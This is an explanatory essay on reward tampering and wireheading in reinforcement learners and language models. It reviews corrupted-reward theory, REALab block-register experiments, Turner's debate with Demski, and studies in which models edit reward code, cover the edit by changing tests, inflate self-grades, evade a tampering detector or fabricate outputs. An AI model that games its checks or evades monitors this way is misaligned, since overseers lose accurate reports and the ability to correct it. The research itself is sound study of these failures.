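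The first result is an impossibility theorem. If the agent cannot rule out any true rewards or any pattern of corruption, then every possible world has a mirror world, in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to hide the difference exactly. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of 9 over ten steps in one world, it collects 1 in the other. No agent can do well in both, so the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

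The shower robot cannot avoid this problem. It may suspect that the reward for showering is false, but it could just as well suspect the reward for baking cakes.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because an agent that allows for every kind of corruption has no reason to think that observed rewards are connected to true ones. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states can be corrupt, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They consider two agents that update their beliefs by probability theory. One maximises observed reward, while the other maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence.

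Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. In a world with 100 states that might be corrupt, their average regret can approach 0.99 per step. The second agent visits every state, then settles in the one whose reading best suggests a high true reward. But it can't rule out another world with the same readings, in which that state is nearly worthless and a state with a low reading has a true reward of 1.

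This is a better answer to the sceptic than the magic box. The second agent is not trying to get reward signals and would gain nothing by faking one. Its goal refers to the right thing and its reasoning is sound, yet it may spend its life in the shower because its evidence fits more than one answer. However, the theorem describes the worst case in a set of worlds that Everitt and colleagues constructed for the proof, and the agent may do well in many of the others. Unlike Cohen's agent, which holds up the card knowingly, this one is misled by a corrupt sensor.

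### Reports from somewhere else

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, all of the robot's readings about showering come from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state.

Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows its sensor can be wrong in at most one of them. It reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose that in each room the agent instead receives a report on both rooms, and both reports give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If either value were wrong, the reports in both rooms would be false, which the agent knows is impossible, so it can conclude that the true values are 0 and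 1.

If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 3, observations from seven states are enough, because at most three are false and the true ones form a majority. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen about showering, or people could evaluate its plans when it is back in the lab.

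The second agent had nearly the maximum regret before, but its average regret now falls to zero over time. Its goal is the same, and it can still enter the shower. Only its evidence has changed, which should help if underdetermined evidence caused its earlier regret.

The result depends on the limit on corruption. If every report could be false, the agent could not distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where every state was corrupt in a consistent way. The limit is reasonable for a sensor that fails in particular places, but less so for an agent that can create corrupt states, because an agent that gained control of everyone who reports to it could exceed any *q* the designers had chosen.

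Decoupled feedback would also do little to help an agent whose goal is the reports themselves. Cohen's agent could treat the person in the kitchen as another camera. The two results therefore solve different parts of the problem. Better evidence helps an agent that already aims at the true reward, while restricting an agent's actions stops it from benefiting from evidence it has manufactured.

### Agents that break an assumption

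Cohen's argument covers only agents that plan to maximise reward, and critics such as Alex Turner deny that training generally produces them. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. He also doubted that an agent could become far better than people at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. He accepts that a narrow agent can do a fixed task well without inferring its goal or trying to obtain reward.

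Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the problem, and have concerns about all five.

A myopic agent cares only about its next few rewards. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave as he describes, because an experiment takes up too much of the time it cares about. In the illustrative calculation, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.1 to the camera hypothesis has a clear reason to test it only if it plans for 14 steps or more. But a myopic agent would still have a reason to use a trick it already knows. If the visitor's sign had revealed the truth about the camera, even an agent that planned one step ahead would hold up the card. Myopic agents would also be poor at work that pays off only after many steps.

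Risk aversion can prevent the test even with a long horizon. If the agent works honestly for 1,000 steps, it expects a total reward of 600 under either hypothesis. If it tests first, it may get 1,000 or only 599.4. An agent that judges plans by their worst plausible result will therefore leave the card alone, but it would also refuse many useful actions that carry a small risk. Cohen told his interviewers that he was trying to make a pessimistic learner of this general kind work in practice, but was stuck on getting it to model its situation both well and efficiently.

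An imitation learner copies what a person would do, so it has no reason to hold up a card unless the person would. The argument doesn't apply to it because the first premise, that the agent plans to maximise reward, is false. But designers often use reinforcement learning because they want a system to pursue a long-term goal in ways they can't demonstrate, which a faithful imitator will not do.

A *quantilizer* chooses at random from the options that score above some threshold, instead of taking the best one. The shower robot would list many ways to get a high reward and pick one, which would probably not be the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in their simplified worlds, the average regret of such an agent is at most

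1 − (1 − √*f*)<sup>2</sup>

where *f* is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1 per cent are corrupt, this is about 0.06, a great improvement on 0.99. If 10 per cent are corrupt, the limit rises to about 0.53. Ordinary random exploration does not give the same protection. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower, an agent that acts at random will usually end up there, so a quantilizer has to choose between states and not between actions. The general version, for worlds where an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one place, needs too much data and computation to be practical.

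In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the goal from what a person does. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that this agent can also gain by altering its evidence, since it may prefer to see behaviour that points to an easier goal. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent can go wrong without altering anything. There are two rooms, and whenever the agent lets the person's action take effect in the second one, it sees the person trying to stay there. Either the person likes that room, or the agent's sensor misreports the person's actions while the agent is there. Both explanations predict exactly the same observations. The agent thinks a working sensor is more likely, so it stays in the second room for good, which is the worst possible plan if the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues note that this example is much more contrived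 than the shower example, so agents that learn from people's actions may be less vulnerable than agents that learn from reward.

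## Simulated agents with movable reward registers, and whether trained agents want reward

The agents so far got their goals from their designers or from their own inferences, but a trained neural network has no such goal written into it. It starts out behaving more or less randomly, and training changes the network slightly after each reward. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built a simulated world in which networks like this could disturb their own feedback, and some learned to do so. Two years later, Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward does not generally make it want reward.

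### A reward stored in two blocks

Most simulators send reward through a channel the agent can't tamper with. In *REALab* (2020), Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe a simulator where all feedback passes through *registers*, which are physical objects in the simulated world. The main kind is a pair of blocks, and the agent receives the distance between them as a number.

Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1. The simulator puts the second block at position 1, so the agent reads 1. If the agent pushes the second block 20 units further from the base, it reads 21, but only until the simulator repositions that block at the next step. If it instead drags the base block 20 units the other way, every later reading is 20 too high, because the simulator still places the second block relative to the base's original position. Kumar and colleagues compare the temporary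 error to a user giving one false answer, and the permanent error to a lasting change in what the user wants.

In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the simulator had written. This measure includes accidents, and they say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the register working. One agent learned from a secure reward channel, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks.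 It still met the criterion in 6 per cent of episodes, which gives a baseline for the others.

The standard agent, which learned from the register, tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Its average true return was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for the agent with the secure channel, although the returns it observed were roughly 300 times larger.

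The agent tampered this much only because it could find the registers. Agents can solve these tasks without noticing the registers. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover tampering, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance.

They also trained a detector on examples of tampering, subtracted a penalty whenever it found signs of tampering, and ended the episode if its confidence exceeded 50 per cent. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that was new to it. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the detector.

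### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues then changed how the agent learns. Their method, *decoupled approval*, replaces reward with a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest rating at each step. The method works as follows:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy to carry out.
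2. It independently draws a second action from the same policy. This is its query.
3. It carries out the first action, which may disturb the register.
4. The supervisor rates the query, and the agent reads the rating from the register, including any error the disturbance has added.
5. Training makes the query action more or less likely, depending on the reading.

The reading is

δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)

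where δ(*s*, *k*) is the true rating of query *k* in situation *s*, and *c*(*s*′) is the error in the situation that follows the executed action.

Suppose the agent can either gather apples, which the supervisor rates at 1, or push a block, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the reading. An ordinary approval agent requests a rating for the action it carries out. The reading is 1 for gathering and 10 for pushing, so training favours pushing.

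Now suppose a decoupled agent chooses each action half the time. It pushes the block on half of its steps, whichever action it asks about, so the error adds an average of 5 to both ratings. It reads an average of 6 for gathering and 5 for pushing. The gap of 1 matches the gap between the true ratings, so training favours gathering. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise pushing as tampering, and in the experiments it didn't try to penalise it.

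Decoupled feedback similarly let the shower robot learn about the shower while it was somewhere else. Here, the agent learns about pushing during time steps when it may be doing something else.

Uesato and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of learning. *Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust how likely the agent is to take each action. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

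| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, reward read from the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

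Most of the improvement comes from learning from approval one step at a time. An ordinary approval agent has no reason to cross the room to reach a block, because it gains nothing from future opportunities to tamper. It collects apples until it comes across a register, throws it to get a high reading, and goes back to collecting apples. Decoupling removes much of the remaining tampering, and the policy-gradient version matches the baseline. Each result averages only two training runs, but tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between runs for all but the standard agents.

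### Where decoupling fails

Drawing the two actions independently does not always prevent tampering. In a small test with the same ratings and error as the apple-and-block example, decoupled Q-learning initially learned to tamper. While the agent preferred pushing, it rarely asked about gathering, so its estimate for gathering rose slowly. When that estimate overtook the one for pushing, the agent switched to gathering and the error disappeared. It now asked mostly about gathering, so that estimate quickly fell towards its true value of 1. The estimate for pushing stayed high, so the agent went back to pushing.

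The correction is to make larger updates for actions the agent rarely asks about. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The agent favoured the right action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and none with ordinary approval.

The proof by Uesato and colleagues also assumes that the error does not depend on the query. Suppose pushing a block added 10 to the feedback only when the query was about pushing, much as an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Feedback on gathering would then be 1, and feedback on pushing would average 10 times the probability that the agent pushes. Training would favour pushing once that probability exceeded 0.1. Decoupling could still protect an agent that rarely pushed at first, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee of this kind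 may be possible.

The supervisor in the experiments was a network trained with access to the true rewards, not a person. A person might struggle to rate actions that the agent never took. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of training, far more than anyone could rate by hand.

In the six years since these experiments, researchers have studied tampering in other kinds of agents. *Satisfied, Not Solving* gave small agents an explicit tamper action in 2026, and others have tested language models, which start reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge from text. But REALab still provides an unusually clear comparison, because its ordinary and decoupled approval agents had the same supervisor and the same access to the blocks, and differed only in which action received credit for a reading.

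That fits poorly with both accounts of tampering, because the designers neither changed what the feedback was about, as a defender of the reference account would recommend, nor limited the agent's opportunities. Uesato and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell what a learning algorithm optimises from its feedback function alone, and have to work it out from how the algorithm updates the agent.

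### Tampering as a habit

Both accounts also assume that the agent has a goal, but an agent can learn to tamper without one.

A policy could have a single adjustable number, the probability of pushing a block when one is in view, which starts at 0.05. Whenever the agent pushes a block and gets a high reading, training raises the number, until it is close to 1. The trained policy reliably tampers, but it contains no prediction of reward or description of the register. If an experimenter stopped training and disconnected the register, the agent would keep pushing blocks.

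The agents in REALab were much more complex than this. The standard agent used a form of Q-learning, so it estimated how much reward would follow each action. This makes it harder to call its tampering a mere habit, although the agent could make such estimates without understanding where the reward comes from.

The approval agent trained by policy gradient is closer to the simple policy. It also predicted approval, but only to make training more stable, not to choose actions. It still tampered in 18 per cent of episodes, three times the baseline. This behaviour does not require the network to represent the register, though it may have done so.

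Even the agent that evaded the detector may not have understood what it was doing. If small movements of both blocks earned reward and large movements ended the episode, training would favour small movements whether or not the agent represented the detector.

Kumar and colleagues also built registers that store a number in the orientation of a block. An experimenter could test for habit by replacing the familiar register with one of these and giving the agent a way to learn how it works without trying it. An agent that wanted high readings would turn the block, while one acting from habit would push it as before.

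### The trash collector and the reward button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward changes an agent's network but does not automatically become what the agent wants. When an agent receives reward, training makes it more likely to act similarly in similar situations. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but later corrected this claim because it is not always true.

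In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. As the AI works, its network is presumably processing information about trash, cans and how to grasp things, so training strengthens the parts that recognise trash and pick it up. Later the AI learns that pressing the button changes its network. It could now press the button itself, but Turner doubts that it would, because it has never received reward for acting on thoughts about the button and so nothing in its training has made it value a press.

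He goes further and argues that a thoughtful AI would avoid pressing the button. If it pressed the button, training would make it more likely to do so again, and it might stop caring about trash, which is a bad outcome by its present values. Hibbard gave the same kind of reason for not becoming an addict.

Turner considers the objection that training selects agents for getting high reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but people do not generally pursue it.

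Theorems show that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume conditions that do not hold in the real world. For example, they assume that the agent tries every action at least once, and a real agent that did this would quickly destroy itself. He therefore does not expect real agents to discover every way to seize their reward.

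Turner still expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values related to reward. In 2023 he added a note restricting his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world, so it does not cover REALab's standard agent, which used Q-learning.

He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. REALab's standard agent seems to qualify in its own simulated room, since it ignored the apples and went to the blocks, but it is unknown whether it would reliably choose reward if the register were unfamiliar. Because the definition depends only on behaviour, an agent can meet it even if its tampering is only a habit.

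*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes target states from success metrics. For the trash collector, the target state could be trash in the can, while reward is the metric that shapes its behaviour during training. Once training ends, the agent keeps choosing actions but no longer learns from reward. The reference account is about the agent's target state. A defender of the exploitation account who calls reward "the objective" may mean only the success metric, which the agent does not necessarily pursue.

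### Turner's charge against Dewey

Dewey claimed that reinforcement learners maximise expected reward by definition. Turner objected that this confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained agent wants. In an exchange with Demski, he said that both the easy and the hard problem of wireheading rest on this mistake. He also thought designers should train good values into the agent itself instead of treating human judgment as a black box for it to consult. He was confident that skilful training on human feedback could do this.

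Demski agreed that Dewey's definition poorly explains why wireheading is a concern, but he still considered it one. His argument is Cohen's box-and-camera problem restated in terms of training. An agent that accurately models whatever produces its reward will predict its rewards at least as well as one that models the task, so no pattern of reward can favour the agent that models the task.

Turner replied that the timing of rewards matters. If an agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, it may already be getting reward for making diamonds when it learns where reward comes from. Training would then do little to give it a new motive. He also denied that agents choose between hypotheses about the source of reward, and focused instead on which influences on the agent's behaviour make rewarded actions more likely.

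Demski doubted that the order of training data matters much in large networks, because he thought each piece has roughly the same effect whenever it arrives. He had low confidence in this view and thought it might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning.

Small experiments suggest that an agent's starting point can affect what it learns, though not always. When Uesato and colleagues started the uncorrected version of decoupled Q-learning with a low value estimate for tampering, it often learned the right behaviour. Ordinary approval learning still went straight to tampering from the same starting point. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a toy model in which the solution the agent learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first.

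Neither result settles the argument between Turner and Demski, because the agents in these models did not first learn a value and then find out how their training worked.

### Planning, exploration and varied training

Critics reply that Turner's argument leaves out agents that plan. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest is pursuing reward, and it will press the button if it correctly predicts that doing so yields reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, which Hutter defined as a reward maximiser, but doubts that any real training process leads to something like AIXI. The agent's prediction could also be wrong, since an agent that has seen reward only after putting away trash might predict none from pressing the button itself.

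The second reply is that an agent may press the button by accident while exploring, and training would then make it more likely to press it again. Turner agrees, and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do. The REALab results support both the reply and Turner's recommendation. Agents did not learn to tamper when the registers were too far away, but the standard agent tampered in most episodes once it could find them. Still, an accident followed by reinforcement might produce only a habit of pressing one particular button.

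*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to explain how training could produce a general motive to seek reward. The model compares reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. Suppose an agent trains on 100 different tasks. A habit of putting away trash helps on only one of them, whereas working out what earns reward and then doing it may help on all 100. Training can therefore strengthen this reasoning on every task, and in the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely. A commenter on the paper adds that thinking about reward may also help an agent explore, and so improve faster.

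Turner had already written in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more consistently than thoughts about any one task, but that training would still favour agents that simply did the rewarded activities. The toy model shows that his conclusion may depend on how varied the training is. It does not show that real training is varied enough, or that what an agent learns about reward on one task carries over to others.

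Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, agrees that agents do not by definition pursue reward, but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Turner argued in 2025 that reward hacking by language models does not show that they pursue reward.

### A learned value function

An agent can also plan without using its reward function to score its plans. In a design Steve Byrnes discussed with Demski, the agent learns a *value function*, which estimates how good a situation or plan is, and uses it to decide what to do. If the agent does something bad, the reward function triggers a change to the value function that makes whatever motivated the agent less attractive in future.

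Byrnes compared the value function to a utility function, and reward to an outsider who occasionally edits it. On this view, his agent resembles Dewey's observation-utility agents and has no automatic reason to wirehead. It uses its current value function to judge the plan of pressing the button, and that function could assign the plan a high or low value, just as, Byrnes noted, some people are hedonists and others are not.

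Demski found this reasonable but messy. Designers would need evidence that eventually ruled out a value function that favoured wireheading, and it is hard to see how reward alone could provide it. He did not want designers to rely on reward as their only feedback. Byrnes acknowledged another problem, that the agent may have a reason to stop anyone from editing its value function.

That second problem makes the agent's behaviour hard to interpret. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the 2022 essay, remarked that the trash collector might want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. It might then seize the button without wanting to press it, and an observer could easily conclude that it wanted reward when its goal was still to put away trash.

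### An agent that could tamper but never has

Suppose the trash collector has worked beside its button for years without touching it. If it wants reward, it probably hasn't pressed the button because it doesn't know how the button works, or because it believes that pressing it wouldn't be worthwhile or would lead people to stop it. Once it learns that pressing the button is safe and effective, it should do so, even if it has never succeeded at tampering before.

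If Turner is right, the same information should not make the agent press the button for reward. An agent that cares about trash might guard the button or move away from it, and a better understanding of training should make it more careful. But if someone pressed the button whenever the agent touched it, the agent could gradually develop a habit of touching it.

An agent that acts only from habit would not respond to the information. It would keep putting away trash until an accident or random exploration led to a rewarded press, and tampering would then become more common through repetition. Its long record of good behaviour before then would show only that it had not yet discovered tampering.

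REALab's results don't show which of these possibilities is correct, because its agents learned what the registers did by disturbing them. To find out, an experimenter would need an agent that could learn how its reward mechanism works before disturbing it, for example by reading a description.

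## Language models given control of their own grades

Unlike REALab's agents, a language model can read the code that computes its reward and work out how to change it before trying. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic gave a model access to its reward code, and on rare occasions the model edited it.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. It earned reward in the first task by agreeing with a user's political views, and in the next by flattering the user. In a later task, it could earn reward by marking unfinished work as done on a checklist. The last task, used only for testing, let the model read and edit a copy of the code that computed its reward, which it had never been able to do in training.

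A model trained on the full series of tasks edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful, without those tasks, never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference.

Denison and colleagues then retrained a model to stop gaming the earlier tasks, which made reward tampering less common but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series of tasks did not prevent tampering either.

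The model had never been rewarded for editing reward code, so the simplest kind of habit, such as an agent that has learned to push a block continuing to push blocks, cannot explain these results. Something the model learned from the flattery and checklist tasks carried over to a new situation.

That could have been a goal of getting reward, but a narrower tendency would also explain it. A model that had learned to alter whatever file recorded its success would edit both a checklist and a reward function, even if it didn't care about the number the function returned. The low rate also counts against a strong desire for reward, because a model with that desire should have tampered in far more than one trial in 700, unless it usually failed to notice the opportunity or expected to be punished.

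*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid et al., 2024) found that the series of tasks was not essential. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game tasks by reflecting repeatedly on their attempts within the same context, with no change to their networks. The experimenters also trained GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring outputs generated through this reflection, and they report that the trained model edited its own reward function "in very rare cases".

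### When the grade is the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting gave a model direct control of its reward, whereas Denison's model had to discover that it could change its reward. Africa and Ting's model answered a question, graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can always take an action that makes its observed reward 1, and no honest action has an expected reward above some limit *r* < 1. An agent that maximises observed reward will then provably always tamper, because each honest step yields at least 1 − *r* less expected reward than tampering.

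For example, suppose *r* is 0.5 and the agent values each reward at 0.9 times the one before. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One honest step followed by tampering forever is worth at most 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The loss is 0.5 no matter how much the agent values the future, because it can always start tampering at the next step.

The tile robot that needed six steps to cover its lens doesn't meet these conditions, since no single action gives it the maximum reward. A self-grading model meets them if its answers are imperfect, because it can always write a 1. But the proof describes the best policy for collecting reward, and training may not find that policy.

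Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence summaries of news stories. They compared three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score of its answer | Reward tracks accuracy |
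| Honest | Yes | The true score of its answer | Average grade within 0.03 of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | Grades exceed accuracy on all three tasks |

Grade inflation here is the average grade minus average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, it reached 0.41 for summaries, where reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. Inflation for summaries was two to three times that for arithmetic, which puts arithmetic at roughly 0.14 to 0.21. In the Honest condition, inflation stayed between −0.02 and 0.03.

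Africa and Ting attribute the gap between tasks to ambiguity, because it is harder to say what makes a good summary than a correct sum. A simpler possible explanation is that a grade cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that gets 85 per cent of its sums right can overrate itself by at most 0.15, however strongly training favours high grades. Africa and Ting also suggest that larger models may wirehead more, since Llama inflated its grades earlier and more than Mistral. But the two models are nearly the same size and come from different companies, so this is weak evidence.

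The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is much stronger because both conditions used the same self-evaluation prompt and differed only in whether the grade set the reward. Models inflated their grades only when training rewarded high grades, so grading their own work was not enough to cause inflation.

Because the conditions shared a prompt, the model could not tell from it which condition it was in, so it did not inflate its grades because it had read that they counted. Suppose it initially writes 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half. The average reward is 0.8, so training makes 1.0 more likely and 0.6 less likely, regardless of how good the answers are. The model ends up writing 1.0 almost every time. A habit of writing high grades would be enough to explain this, so the model's goal need not be about reward.

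The model also did not sacrifice performance on the task to get a better grade. In the Selfgrade condition, a good answer received no extra reward unless the model graded it higher, so the model could learn little about summarizing from the training.

The Honest condition keeps the self-evaluation but ties reward to the true score, so the model no longer controls its reward. Decoupled approval reduced tampering in REALab in much the same way, by changing how feedback reached the agent's training. The reference account and the exploitation account both predict that inflation will stop under the Honest condition. The experiment therefore clearly supports tying reward to the true score when designing a training process, but it can't settle the dispute between the two accounts.

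### Perfect answers and suspicious reasoning

In the Selfgrade condition, the reward was wrong whenever the model overrated itself. Accurate rewards would not necessarily have taught it to behave well. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found a case where a model behaved worse after training, even though every answer it trained on was acceptable.

They used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was incorrect. A program could pass the incorrect test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

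1. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that otherwise it would not be rewarded. It produced hacks 28 per cent of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and selected answers that were not hacks. Another language model checked the selection, and the experimenters searched it by hand and removed two or three hacks that the checker had missed. This left 146 examples.
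3. They deleted the instruction that encouraged hacking and trained GPT-4o-mini on the examples.
4. They tested the trained model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A control model, trained on non-hacks with the instruction still in place, hacked less often than before.

Each example consisted of reasoning followed by code, and only the code determined whether the example was selected. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test case wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered a workaround that would pass the test anyway, and then wrote the correct program. The code belonged in the training data, but training on the example also made the model more likely to think about workarounds when the prompt had not asked for them.

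The reasoning varied across examples. Half mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified a test case as incorrect.

Azarbal and colleagues considered another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself even though the text does not express the trait. Because this should not work well between different models, they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But every model hacked more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

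Several readers of the post suggested training on the code without the reasoning, and the experimenters agreed that this would be valuable. If the increase then disappeared, the reasoning would almost certainly be the cause. The experimenters had confirmed the effect only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

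Even so, the result is awkward for both accounts. The model never benefited from a hack during this training, so it was not doing what would earn the most reward. A defender of the reference account could say that the model acquired the goal of passing tests instead of writing correct programs. That would explain the hacks, but so would a stronger habit of thinking about tests.

In the bridge builder's case, the labels fitted two goals equally well, so no amount of such data could separate them. Here, a model that never hacked would fit the selected answers perfectly, while the trained model fits them imperfectly. One reader guessed that much longer training on the same examples would eventually reduce hacking. If so, the correct labels do favour the right behaviour, but a short period of training can still move a model away from it.

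A correct signal therefore does not guarantee a correct goal, partly because training strengthens everything that came before the answer, even if the signal is correct only about the answer itself. The experimenters could also have rejected suspicious reasoning, but researchers are reluctant to train a model against a monitor of its reasoning because the model may learn to hide its intentions.

Something similar may be happening on a larger scale. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as maths and programming. Gaming was 32 to 170 per cent more common after the training. It rose by an average of 43 per cent on non-coding tasks and 301 per cent on coding tasks. The researchers cannot tell how much of the increase came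 from hacks that earned reward during training and how much from the styles of reasoning that such training encourages.

### Turner's reply

By 2025, reward hacking by language models was so common that people asked Alex Turner whether it had refuted his 2022 claim that training with reward does not generally make a system want reward. In December he replied that it had not. He argued that his essay was about systems that try to raise their reward for its own sake, whereas almost all the observed cases were specification gaming, such as hard-coding the expected test answers into a program.

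The behaviours that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues later recorded mostly fit this description. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. In another task, models recorded invalid sales to reach a quota. All the leading models the researchers tested gamed the specification in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

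The results also suggest that some models had misjudged what their users would accept. When the experimenters told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of made-up summaries fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. A specific instruction not to exploit the sales task reduced gaming of that task to nearly zero. A model whose main goal was the score should have responded less to these instructions, unless it expected a penalty. But such instructions worked less well in the coding tasks, and people who deploy a model will not know every exploit they need to forbid.

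Turner's division leaves out an important case. Someone responding to him described an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always read zero. This is sensor tampering, because the timer, like a camera, supplies information to the scoring mechanism. Falsifying the measurement goes beyond finding an unintended solution, but the AI could have done it without caring about the number its training process would receive.

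### What would show that a model wants reward

Turner's second point was that nobody had good data on whether models pursue reward in ways that don't involve tampering. A model pursuing reward may behave exactly like one trying to finish its task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues later tried to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) by changing what models believed about their graders.

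*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts DeepMind's gridworlds for language models, giving them a text version of the grid and a list of actions but no description of the task. In a tomato-watering task, an agent can interfere with its observations so that dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.26, compared with a hidden score of 3.41 for tomatoes that were really watered. The model might have stumbled into what looks like sensor tampering, because it had not been told to water the tomatoes.

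Good behaviour can also mislead an observer. In another gridworld, a tile can interrupt the agent, and the hidden score rewards the agent for not resisting. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. After it was shut down, it concluded that it had collected the item.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, then, but Turner warned that it may not reveal a motive. Suppose a model writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X." He gave four possible explanations:

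- It is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It has read that AI systems think about reward, and it is imitating them.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

In his 2022 essay, he argued against only the last of these. The experiment with perfect answers shows one ordinary way the word might enter a model's reasoning. The prompt that generated the examples told the model it would not be rewarded if it failed the tests.

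A model's motive remains ambiguous even when it must choose directly between reward and good behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included multiple-choice questions that offered a misaligned action that would earn high reward and an aligned action that would not. A model might choose the misaligned action to get the reward, or because it took the mention of reward as a hint about which answer the questioner wanted.

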